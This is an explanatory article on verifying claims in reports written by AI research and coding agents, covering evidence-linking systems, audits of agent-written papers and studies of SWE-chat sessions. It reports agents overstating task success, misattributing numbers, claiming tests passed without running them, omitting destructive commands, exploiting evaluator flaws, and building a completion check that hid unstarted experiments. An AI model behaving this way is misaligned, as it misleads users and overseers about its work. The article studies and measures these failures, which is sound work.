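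### Following a number through Science One

Google's system links statements to their evidence before it writes the finished text. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced the system in May 2026, and *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presented it under that name to a wider audience in July. Its main rule, Chain-of-Evidence, requires every claim to lead through a recorded chain to a source. The source is a recorded output, such as a log line, if the claim is a number, and the code if it describes a method.

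One of its test tasks, Cloudcast, is to reduce the cost of sending data across cloud networks, and the system's best solution scored 618.08. An evaluator program supplied with the task computes such a score, and the system keeps the evaluator's raw outputs in a record that, according to Meng and Pfister, is read-only. A language model then drafts an outline of the paper and attaches an evidence tag to each factual claim. A tag for the score might look like this, with an invented line number:

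```
{source: "experimental_log.md:212"}
```

A program confirms that the file exists and that the reported score matches the best run's score. A model then looks for contradictions and exaggeration, and another model call rewrites or drops the claims that failed. The system writes the sections of the paper only after these steps, again tagging each sentence that contains a number.

The Claim Verifier checks this draft because rewording and rounding can introduce new errors. For each numerical claim, it compares the number in the sentence with the number in the log and accepts the claim if they differ by no more than 5 per cent. It also searches three lines on either side of the cited line. For a claim about a method, it checks how much the sentence's wording overlaps with the cited part of the log. For a citation, a language model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence.

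These tolerances would be too loose for the warm-up report. The old loss of 2.31 is only 3 per cent above the new loss of 2.24, so a sentence that gave 2.31 as the new loss would pass even though its tag pointed to 2.24. If the log had one line per run, the verifier could also accept run 14's loss as run 17's. The separate check on the best run's score offers some protection, but only for the main result.

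Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1 per cent) passed. Meng and colleagues examined the 12 failures and found at most four real mismatches. In the others, the program had mistaken something else for a result, such as the "80GB" in the name of a graphics processor. They therefore put the true rate at about 99 per cent, which corrects for false alarms but not for wrong numbers that passed.

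In the last step, a model rewrites the sentences that failed and strips out all the tags. Readers of the finished paper therefore can't click from a number to its log line, unlike readers of a linked data-to-paper manuscript. The two accounts also differ on claims that go beyond their evidence. Meng and Pfister write that the system restates such claims cautiously rather than removing them, while Meng and colleagues write that it removes claims it cannot support.

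### The audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues also wrote an audit that works without the tags, so that they could apply it to other systems. It has four checks:

- Score verification runs the submitted solution again and compares the result with the score in the paper. The two must agree within 1 per cent, or within three standard deviations of the repeated scores if that is larger.
- The specification check asks language models whether the solution breaks the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.
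- Reference verification looks up each entry of the bibliography in scholarly databases to find phantom references, which are entries for papers that don't exist.
- The method check asks language models whether the paper describes the algorithm in the code.

They ran ScientistOne and four open-source rivals on five problems in computer systems, three times each, which gave 15 papers per system. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Score verification covers only 12 papers per system because the scores for one problem depend on machine speed.

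| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke task rules | Phantom references | Methods matching the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

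DeepScientist had the highest rate of phantom references, at 21 per cent. Some of the wrong scores were misattributions. In one paper by AI Scientist v2, the submitted solution scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39, a figure from a different experiment in the same run. The model that wrote the paper had summaries of every experiment and did not use only the one for the submitted code. Four of the system's seven failures were misattributions like this, and in one of them the paper reported a worse score than the solution's actual score.

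A report can give a correct score and still misdescribe the code that produced it. AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 3,311 for a scheduling problem, within about 3 per cent of the result the auditors got when they reran the code. But the paper described a fast approximate cost model, while the code ran the full simulator at every step.

ScientistOne's developers chose these checks and designed parts of the system to pass them. For example, the reference check tests only whether a paper exists, and ScientistOne takes every reference from a database, so it should nearly always pass. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it.

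Meng and colleagues also had to adapt the rival systems to tasks those systems were not designed for. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 solutions crashed when rerun because they needed helper files that the test did not include. AI Scientist v2 needed new goals for each stage of its work, and the researchers advise against comparing it with the others on task rules or methods.

ScientistOne's reported score of zero task-rule violations is wrong by its builders' own account. In a task about arranging tables, AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne independently found the same trick of moving values between columns, which the evaluator does not detect. Five language models judged each paper, and a violation counted only if a majority objected. AI-Researcher's violation was counted, but only two judges objected to DeepScientist's paper and one to ScientistOne's. Human reviewers removed false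 alarms from the results of this check but did not add the two known misses. If they had, AutoResearchClaw would be the only system with no violations.

That disclosure, in the paper's appendix, makes the rest of the audit easier to trust. The phantom references are the strongest result because Meng and colleagues list them, so anyone can search for them, and the difference between 42 of 201 and 0 of 337 is too large to be chance. The method check is weaker evidence because ScientistOne beat AI-Researcher by only two papers and language models made the judgements.

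ScientistOne's one failure on that check was a paper that claimed to use a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model. The code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model, and the Claim Verifier had missed the error. In their July post, Meng and Pfister use "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of what rival systems wrote. Readers would have to open the paper to learn that the phrase comes from Google's own system.

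### Citations of logs and tests in Codex

The warm-up report is closer to what a coding agent writes. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (16 May 2025) announced such an agent and promised "verifiable evidence of its actions through citations of terminal logs and test outputs". OpenAI says in an addendum to a system card (its published safety report on a model) that it trained Codex to give these citations.

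The announcement includes the instructions that Codex received. If Codex has read files or run commands, it must add citations to its final response. A file citation gives the path and line numbers, and a terminal citation gives the identifier of the terminal output and the line numbers. The cited lines must be directly relevant to the word or clause before the citation. For example, in "I raised the warm-up to 2,000 steps and all tests pass", Codex would cite line 40 of train.yaml after the first clause and the test output after the second, so the reader would know which citation belongs to which claim.

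A Codex file citation doesn't include a commit identifier, so it can go out of date. It also shows only the file's current contents, so line 40 would confirm the new value of 2,000 but not the old value of 500. To support the old value, Codex would have to cite a diff that it had displayed in the terminal.

The instructions also keep citations out of the message attached to a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code into a project. A colleague who reviews the change on GitHub may therefore see the agent's claims without the evidence.

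The instructions tell the model to make sure the line numbers are correct, but the announcement doesn't mention a program that checks them or how often they are right. The announcement tells users to review all the code themselves before using it. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced a newer model, GPT-5-Codex, that September. The May instructions are therefore good evidence that a commercial coding agent has offered such links, but not of what Codex or its competitors offer in late 2026.

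### Links made during the work and links made at the end

Meng and colleagues conclude that papers are easier to verify if a system builds the chain of evidence as it produces each claim than if it reconstructs the chain later. Their results for references support this. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory, and 21 per cent of DeepScientist's references and 9 per cent of AI-Researcher's were phantoms. The three systems that retrieved references from databases had almost none. AutoResearchClaw's three phantom references were all the same entry, a real paper under the wrong title in a list that the system's developers had compiled by hand.

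The audit doesn't settle the question for numbers, because none of the four rivals links its numbers to logs at any stage. In a fair test, one agent would write two reports from the same files, tagging each claim as it wrote the first and adding links to the second only after writing it. People would then check both sets of links. *EviGraph* (2026), which describes another research system, reaches a conclusion similar to that of Meng and colleagues. The system inspects and repairs its evidence during the research, and its developers report that this improves reliability and the quality of the work.

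Linking claims to sources early helps most when a project has many near-identical logs. ScientistOne chooses which log line to cite after the experiments end, and Codex does so when it writes its final response. In data-to-paper, the model receives each number with its label, so it only has to copy both.

The data-to-paper system can label its numbers because every result passes through a fixed series of steps that the program controls. A coding agent, by contrast, can run almost any command, and its results may appear anywhere in the output. As a compromise, Codex uses identifiers for pieces of terminal output. These distinguish the outputs of two test runs even if the text is the same, but the model still has to cite the right one.

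## An audit of numbers in papers written by AI agents

In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured by hand how often agents without a linking scheme report a number from the wrong run, which the builders' accounts don't show. They took papers that AI agents had written for a public benchmark and looked up individual numbers in the files the agents left behind. They also wrote a program, the checker, that automates part of this work. They did not build the agents or the benchmark, but they did evaluate their own checker.

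### The benchmark and its integrity gate

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine AI agents 15 open research problems, nearly all from scientists at US national laboratories. Each problem was an unpublished follow-up to a scientist's own paper. The agent received that paper with its code and data, worked without a time limit, and handed in a new paper with its own code and logs. The instructions required every number in the new paper to trace to an entry in the logs.

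The language model GPT-6-Astra graded each of the 135 submissions four times against a list of criteria. A submission passed the integrity gate only if it met every integrity criterion in at least three of the four gradings. Of the 135, 21 passed: 11 by GPT-6-Astra itself, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. No submission by the other six agents passed, and none of the 21 also passed the later gates for completeness and scientific merit.

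The judge applied about 18 integrity criteria to each submission. It gave a pass in 80 per cent of these verdicts, but a paper that fails a single criterion fails overall. Submissions failed criteria that compare the paper with the code 52 per cent of the time, and those on tracing numbers 38 per cent of the time. They failed criteria for overt cheating, such as typing results directly into the code, about 1 per cent of the time. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs show 320, or ten seeds when the agent ran nine.

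Lee and colleagues call the 114 failing submissions "not honest". Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret the same verdicts as a mismatch between the write-up and the work. The files don't show whether an agent was dishonest, because a paper that reports ten seeds instead of nine looks the same whether the agent miscounted or lied.

The failing submissions took a median of 9.2 hours, against 2.3 hours for those that passed. This association disappears in a regression that accounts for the agent and the problem. The slower agents had lower integrity scores, but a given agent did no worse on its longer runs.

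### Real numbers in the wrong place

Two members of the research team labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. For each number, they saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could open other files. They did not see the checker's verdict.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result entry gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
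| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No entry in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89 per cent) were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The researchers had deliberately included extra numbers that the checker had certified, so they also reweighted the sample, which lowered the share to 81 per cent. For example, if a paper had 120 uncertified numbers and the annotators labelled 12 of them, each would count as ten.

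| What the paper reported | What the value was in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation, 0.0453, from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method (how close a quantum state is to its target) | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| A mean error over three seeds | The error for one seed |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum operations | A time of 1.57 seconds in a log |

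The last example shows why the split between 47 and 6 should be interpreted cautiously. Chance matches are common when a folder contains thousands of results. When the researchers shifted reported numbers slightly, so that they were certainly wrong, 88 per cent of the shifted values still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and the labelling rules would then class it as "wrong source". Even if the agents had invented all 53 numbers, the split could have been similar.

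The kind of match is better evidence of a mix-up than the number of matches. A mix-up is more likely when the value belongs to the same measure for the baseline method than when it belongs to a timer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that only a few of the 47 matched unrelated lines such as timers, which supports their conclusion that misattribution is a major type of failure. But their paper gives no count for each pattern, so the true share could be well below 81 per cent.

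The rules can also count a correct number as unsupported. In the warm-up report, the mean loss of 2.24 can be calculated from five rows of results.csv. If the agent never saved that mean, the only 2.24 in the file is the loss for seed 5, so an annotator following the rules would mark the claim "wrong source". *CryptoAnalystBench* would have classed it as derived. Some of the six "not found" values also appear to have been calculated by the agents during writing and never saved.

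The labels are fairly consistent. The two annotators agreed on 94 per cent of the 48 numbers they both labelled (κ = 0.89). The first annotator revised four of these labels after an AI-assisted review found that they broke the written rules. Without the revisions, κ is 0.75. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 labels stayed the same and the other five moved towards "wrong source". The count of traceable numbers may therefore be slightly too high.

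### How the checker identifies a source

The checker uses fixed rules and no language model. It reads a paper's source text and extracts every number that has a decimal point, a percentage sign or an exponent. It skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts, years or labels. In the warm-up report it would examine 2.31 and 2.24 but ignore the 212 tests and the 2,000 steps.

The checker uses files that programs wrote, such as logs and result tables, as evidence. It leaves out the agent's notes and code, because finding a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. During the first round of labelling, the researchers noticed that the checker was also indexing rendered copies of the papers by mistake, so a paper could serve as evidence for itself. They corrected this before drawing the second sample.

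The first step is value matching. An entry matches if it rounds to the reported number at the reported precision, so 0.87487 matches 0.8749. This rule is usually stricter than ScientistOne's 5 per cent tolerance.

The second step compares words. Let *C* be the set of content words around the number in the paper, and *E* the set of words in the entry's label, line and file path. The entry's score is

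*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|),

where |*C* ∩ *E*| is the number of words the two sets share and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of different words in both together. Suppose that a sentence has nine content words, and that the sentence and the entry have 16 different words between them. If they share three words, the score is 3 / (4 × 3) = 0.25. If they share one, it is 0.08. The checker takes the highest score among the matching entries, ignoring bulk data such as very long tables, and requires at least 0.12.

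The third step tests whether a wrong number would have scored just as well. The checker replaces the reported value with up to ten decoys, which lie 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of the last digit above and below it, and scores each one with the same surrounding words. It then computes

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys).

The strict version of the checker certifies a number only if *p* is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, a number fails if even one decoy ties its score, because the tie raises *p* from 1/11 to 2/11.

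Two numbers from the audit illustrate the steps. One paper gives a quantum system's "half-chain entropy" as 0.8749 bits. Two entries match this value, and the better match is 0.87487, labelled half_chain_entropy_bits. It scores 0.38 and no decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. Another paper gives 0.1000 as the result of a model. This value matches 24 entries, but the best match is a configuration setting that scores 0.11, only 0.01 below the threshold, so the checker does not certify the number. The annotators labelled the first number traceable and the second "wrong source".

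The checker's result for the mean of 2.24 in the warm-up report would depend on how the agent stored that mean. If only results.csv exists, the matching entry is the loss for seed 5. Four of the ten decoys (2.22, 2.26, 2.30 and 2.32) are also losses of single runs in the same column. If those four score as high as the real value, *p* is 5/11, or 0.45, and the checker correctly rejects the match, because one seed's loss is not the mean. If the agent had saved the average under the label mean_validation_loss, the shared word "mean" could raise the real value's score above those of the decoys.

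### The checker and a language model on the same numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the strict settings before anyone labelled a number. They compared the checker with simpler matching and with a verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the three closest entries. They also tried replacing the word score with an embedding model's similarity score. The table covers 129 numbers that they had not used to tune any method, of which 94 were traceable and 35 were not.

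| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable numbers found (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 33 | 74 |
| Embedding score | 21 | 20 | 1 | 95 |
| Embedding score and decoys | 54 | 40 | 14 | 74 |
| Strict checker | 57 | 51 | 6 | 89 |
| Model verifier | 102 | 91 | 11 | 89 |
| Checker and model agree | 52 | 51 | 1 | 98 |

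Value matching rejects very few numbers. It accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported ones, depending on the sample, so its precision is close to the share of all numbers that were traceable. The embedding model did worse than plain word overlap because labels in result files depend on exact words. For example, a label ending in "std" marks a standard deviation, but an embedding model may treat it as similar to the label for the mean.

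Across all 211 labelled claims, the strict checker certified 85 numbers and was right about 78 (92 per cent). It found 49 per cent of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample, but only about a third after reweighting, because the sample over-represents numbers the checker had certified. The model found 95 per cent of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. At those rates, if half the numbers in a report were unsupported, about 27 per cent of the numbers the model accepted would be unsupported.

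The model's results also depend on the checker, which selected the three entries the model received. Chen, Zhao and colleagues give a model more freedom in FabScore, which also evaluates papers claim by claim. Their coding agent examines the code behind each number or figure label, runs code, and chooses among six verdicts that cover fabricated, reproducible and unverifiable claims. Running the code can expose a calculation that never worked, which matching against stored files cannot do, but it may take far more computation.

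The decoy test did not improve the checker's precision on the human labels, which was 92 per cent with or without it. The word score alone accepted 103 numbers, of which 95 were traceable. But on shifted values that were certainly wrong, adding the decoy test cut the share accepted from 18.9 to 1.3 per cent. A user who worries only about mix-ups could drop the decoys and find more traceable numbers, but they are worth keeping if the agent might also invent results.

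### Uncertified numbers

The checker left 126 of the labelled claims uncertified, but 80 of them (63 per cent) were traceable, so a reader who treated "not certified" as "false" would usually be wrong. Missing certificates mostly reflect the limits of word matching, though a certificate is good evidence that a number has a source.

The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker had found the right entry, but the score fell just below the threshold, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and many other words. In six, nearby decoys matched equally well, as happens in dense tables of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a vague label. The researchers suggest letting the checker certify what it can, then using a model to sort the rest for a person to review. When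 the model called an uncertified number traceable, it was right 80 per cent of the time.

They also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions containing 14,577 numbers. On average it certified 76 per cent of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17 per cent in those of the other seven agents. They attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents.

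That comparison is weak because the sample, by design, contained a similar share of certified numbers from every submission. Even if every number in GPT-6-Astra's papers were traceable, the checker would be finding about three-quarters of them, compared with about a third across the labelled papers. So part of the gap may come from how clearly each agent labels its results. Clear labels also help human readers, but they don't make the numbers more accurate.

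The two kinds of check gave different results for Claude Opus 5.5. It met 93 per cent of the judge's integrity criteria in the submissions examined, but the checker certified only 14 per cent of its numbers. Only two or three of the criteria the judge applies to each paper concern tracing numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 may report its headline results correctly and the rest less carefully, but the researchers did not label enough of its numbers to test this hypothesis.

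### A second judge

GPT-6-Astra, the official judge, gave its own papers the most passes, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven submissions that GPT-6-Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6-Astra had passed.

Both judges rated OpenAI's agents best, Anthropic's next and those with public weights last, so the ranking does not seem to come from GPT-6-Astra favouring its own maker's agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient overall, especially towards Anthropic's agents. The difference in leniency between the groups was not statistically significant, but 30 submissions are too few to rule out favouritism.

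Some of the disagreement may be noise. Claude Opus 5.5 graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues had it grade 52 submissions four times each, and its four integrity decisions matched for 69 per cent of them, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-6-Astra. The figure of 21 passes out of 135 therefore depends on which model graded the submissions and how many times.

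No one has established which judge is more accurate. Lee and colleagues compared the official judge with scientists who read some of the papers. The comparison covered whether the papers met their goals, what their weaknesses were and how good the science was, but not whether their numbers could be traced to the logs.

All of these results come from one benchmark in the computational sciences, with papers in a format programs can easily read. The benchmark-wide run left out 36 submissions, many because their files were too large, and agents may lose track of results most often in large folders. The share of misattributed numbers could differ for a coding agent that makes one small change and runs one set of tests.

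A supported number can also describe a flawed experiment. In one run that Lee and colleagues inspected, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked whether the work was complete against the list of scheduled runs instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete. A paper that repeated this figure would match its log, although four of the planned experiments had never started.

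## What coding agents report and what their logs show

The papers in that audit came from a benchmark. Testing work reports from ordinary programming requires sessions with real developers and a log of everything the agent did. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of such sessions. Developers contribute by installing Entire, an open-source tool that records their sessions with a coding agent and stores the recordings in the project's public repository. A recording holds the developer's prompts, the agent's replies and every tool call, such as a file edit or a command, with its result. Entire also links the recording to the commits from the session, so a researcher can compare the agent's report with both the log and the code.

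The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 repositories. By September the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. About 69 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and about 16 per cent came from Entire's own repository. The collection contains no private company code. If a developer abandons an agent's work altogether, the log never reaches the public repository, so some of the worst sessions are probably missing too.

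### Claims that users disputed

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 picked out the episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

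The agent misreported its own work in 22.58 per cent of the episodes, typically by claiming success too early. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while objections of all kinds became less frequent. The rise is not statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools taken separately, so some of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting makes up more of the episodes (26.66 per cent, against 20.36 per cent in editors).

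In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started from 1,221 of these annotations of misreporting and kept only the cases in which the user had challenged a statement about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the mistake. The challenge identifies the disputed claim, and the admission is good evidence that something was wrong with it. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if it is false or if the agent's records don't support it. Wallat and colleagues used "faithful" differently, to describe a citation to a source that the model had actually used.

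The researchers compared each claim with the log and sorted 339 claims into four categories. They left another 56 unsorted because the records did not contain enough information to classify them. The shares in the table add up to more than 100 per cent because some claims fit two categories.

| Category | Claims | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3 | The agent raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still asked for 100 |
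| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3 | The report gave 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4 | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3 | The agent edited a list on the settings page and reported the change as part of a different panel |

Overstated success may dominate complaints partly because users notice it. They discover a broken feature when they try to use it, but they can easily miss a wrong count or source. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked up numbers that nobody had complained about, most of the unsupported ones were misattributed.

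Resolving a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few disputes went on much longer.

### Real evidence that did not establish the claim

In one of the disputed cases, an agent had to add merged changes to an existing pull request. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request took its code from a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository. The agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request didn't change.

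The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again under the branch name it expected, but this had no effect because it was still pushing to the wrong repository. It eventually found the mistake and pushed the commit to the fork.

The merge, the tests and the first push all happened, and links to their logs would have confirmed this. But those logs don't show that the pull request contains the merge. The agent had to check that by comparing the latest commit in the pull request with the one it had made, and it did so only at the end of the exchange.

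In another case, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported production "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but for an older commit. With letters in place of commit identifiers, the records amount to this:

```
fix pushed         commit B
health result      healthy, commit A
running process    commit A
```

Taken alone, "Production is healthy" was true, because the old version was working. But the AIS test applies to the full claim that production is running commit B and is healthy, which the health result doesn't support. A reader who opened this result could have caught the error by comparing two identifiers. The push output in the first case would have helped less, because the reader would also have needed to know which repository the pull request drew from.

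### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim

A sample of disputed claims leaves out reports that users accepted, so it can't show how often reports contain unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues therefore drew 500 other SWE-chat sessions at random and took one complete report from each where they could. After they excluded reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify, 435 remained, of which 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 33 to 42 per cent.

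| Unfaithful claims in the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| None found | 273 |
| One | 62 |
| Two | 43 |
| Three or more | 57 |

One author labelled the claims using the conversation and tool records from before the report, and another verified the labels. A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. The headline figure gives a wrong count the same weight as a claim about a deployment that never happened, so it doesn't mean that 37 per cent of reports would have led a developer to a bad decision.

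Baumann and colleagues cite a much lower figure for the same collection. A team at Transluce, a research lab, found that agents oversold their success in 1.8 per cent of sessions. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions, because Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim about the work, including faulty explanations.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a verifier that runs on GPT-6 Astra. Its input is a report and the log of the work that led up to it, so it doesn't include any objection the user made afterwards. FaithDetector picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the log using the four categories as a guide, and gives a verdict on each with evidence and reasons. The baseline is the same model, given the same material and a one-sentence request to find any unfaithful claims.

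The evaluation covers 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The paper gives only percentages, but the counts in the table reproduce them all.

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged (of 484) | Faithful claims flagged (of 1,872) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 86.98 | 90.93 |
| Baseline | 289 | 78 | 59.71 | 78.75 |

Recall here is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. About one claim in five was unfaithful. A reviewer who checked only what FaithDetector flagged would have examined 463 claims instead of 2,356 and missed 63 unfaithful ones.

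One false alarm concerned a report that the command "npm install" had created package-lock.json. The file was absent before the command ran, and the command succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because npm normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because no later step confirmed that the file existed.

These scores depend on labels from the team that built the detector. The second author verified the first author's labels instead of labelling the claims independently, and the paper gives no measure of agreement for these labels. The paper also warns that the labels may share errors with the detector. The baseline never received a definition of "unfaithful", so some of FaithDetector's advantage may come from having access to the rules behind the labels.

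The scoring also leaves out claims that the annotators couldn't settle, and it counts an alarm only if it matches a claim on their list. In practice, a user would have to look into the other alarms too.

### Actions missing from the report

A check that starts from a report's claims can't flag an action the report never mentions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured what share of logged actions reports mention, using a release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions. On average, a report's claims referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions in the log.

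The figure is low partly because the method matches each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report that makes four claims about 59 actions can't score above 7 per cent, even if one claim covers several actions, such as "I updated all 12 configuration files". Readers also don't need to hear about most file reads and searches.

Some omissions matter more, such as leaving out a command that is hard to undo. Of the 355,942 tool calls in the collection, 1,148 matched a pattern for such commands, which include forced pushes and recursive deletions. Every link in the warm-up report could be right even if the agent had also deleted the results of last week's runs. Somebody would have to search the log for deletions to find out, whatever the report contained.

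*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with their logs in a small controlled test. It counted the runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command and never mentioned it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did at least one of these in five of its 18 runs, and Claude Code did in two. Most of the 14 configurations tested never did any of them.

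Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with plans the agents had written earlier. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Part of this pattern follows from the formula, because a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log when the log contains every planned step in order. The pattern among agents that abandoned their plans is more informative. It suggests checking that the evidence for a completed step includes more than the plan to do it.

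### A model that accepted too many claims

If a claim named a file or a command, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched it to the log by rule. They gave the claims the rules couldn't match to a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, along with the candidate actions from the session. To test the model, they had 99 of these claims checked by hand, without sight of its verdicts, to see whether any action in the log supported each one.

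| Judged by hand | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two sets of verdicts agree on 55 of the 99 claims. Chance alone would produce about 45 agreements, so κ is only 0.185. The model was lenient, accepting 37 of the 63 claims rejected in the hand coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published this failure and drew no conclusions from the model's overall finding that 35.3 per cent of claims were unsupported.

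FaithDetector's counts give a κ of about 0.86, although its test reports also came from SWE-chat. This is probably partly because FaithDetector runs on a much stronger model. Even the baseline, which uses that model without the four categories, caught 60 per cent of the unfaithful claims, while Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 41 per cent of the unsupported ones. But a strong model can also be lenient, as Claude Opus 5.5 was with misattributed numbers in the audit of agent-written papers.

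The 99 claims were probably harder as well. They came from the claims that simple rules couldn't match, and hand coding required a yes or no for each, even when the log was ambiguous. Yang and colleagues removed the claims they couldn't settle before scoring FaithDetector.

The question the model was asked may also have mattered. If a report claims that all tests pass, a model asked to find a supporting action can usually find one on the same subject, such as a search through the test files. A model asked to find unfaithful claims may be more likely to detect that no tests ran. Running FaithDetector on the same 99 claims would help separate these explanations.

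### Linking an outcome to the step that verified it

In most of the claims rejected by hand, the agent reported a result but had taken no action that could have produced it. In one report, the agent said that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files for certain words and had not run any tests. In another, the agent said that it had pushed its changes, but its last command only displayed the state of the repository.

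Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich separate claims about actions from claims about outcomes. Of the 20,641 claims they extracted, 62.7 per cent described an action, 32.0 per cent described an outcome, and the rest described something the agent had not done. The evidence for an action is the tool call that performed it. For example, the claim "I posted a review comment on pull request 22" can link to the command that posted the comment. The link should include the command's output, because a command can fail.

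A claim about an outcome needs a link to the step that verified the outcome, not only to the change meant to produce it. The table applies this to the warm-up report and three of the SWE-chat cases.

| Claim | What the agent did | What would verify the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All 212 tests pass | Edited train.yaml | A test log for commit 3f9a |
| The pull request has the merged changes | Pushed a branch | The latest commit in the pull request |
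| The fix is live and production is healthy | Pushed the fix | A health result for the new commit |
| The plugin starts normally | Rebuilt the plugin | A start inside the real program |

In the plugin case, the agent tested the rebuilt plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The report then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung at the next attempt. A link to the test would have been accurate, but the test supported only a narrower claim. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the result with the mock client and added that startup in the real program still needed checking.

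Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that the software displaying a report should mark outcome claims that no step in the log verifies. A program could also flag some outdated checks without a language model. For example, if an agent edited the code after its last test run, the log can't show that the final version passes.

### Completion claims in AgentSWE

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found reports with this fault. In this benchmark, coding agents build new agents or extend and improve existing ones. For two of the three groups of tasks, the researchers compared the agents' final reports with their logs, the files they delivered and the feedback they received while working. AI agents proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

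| Final reports | Building a new agent | Improving an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
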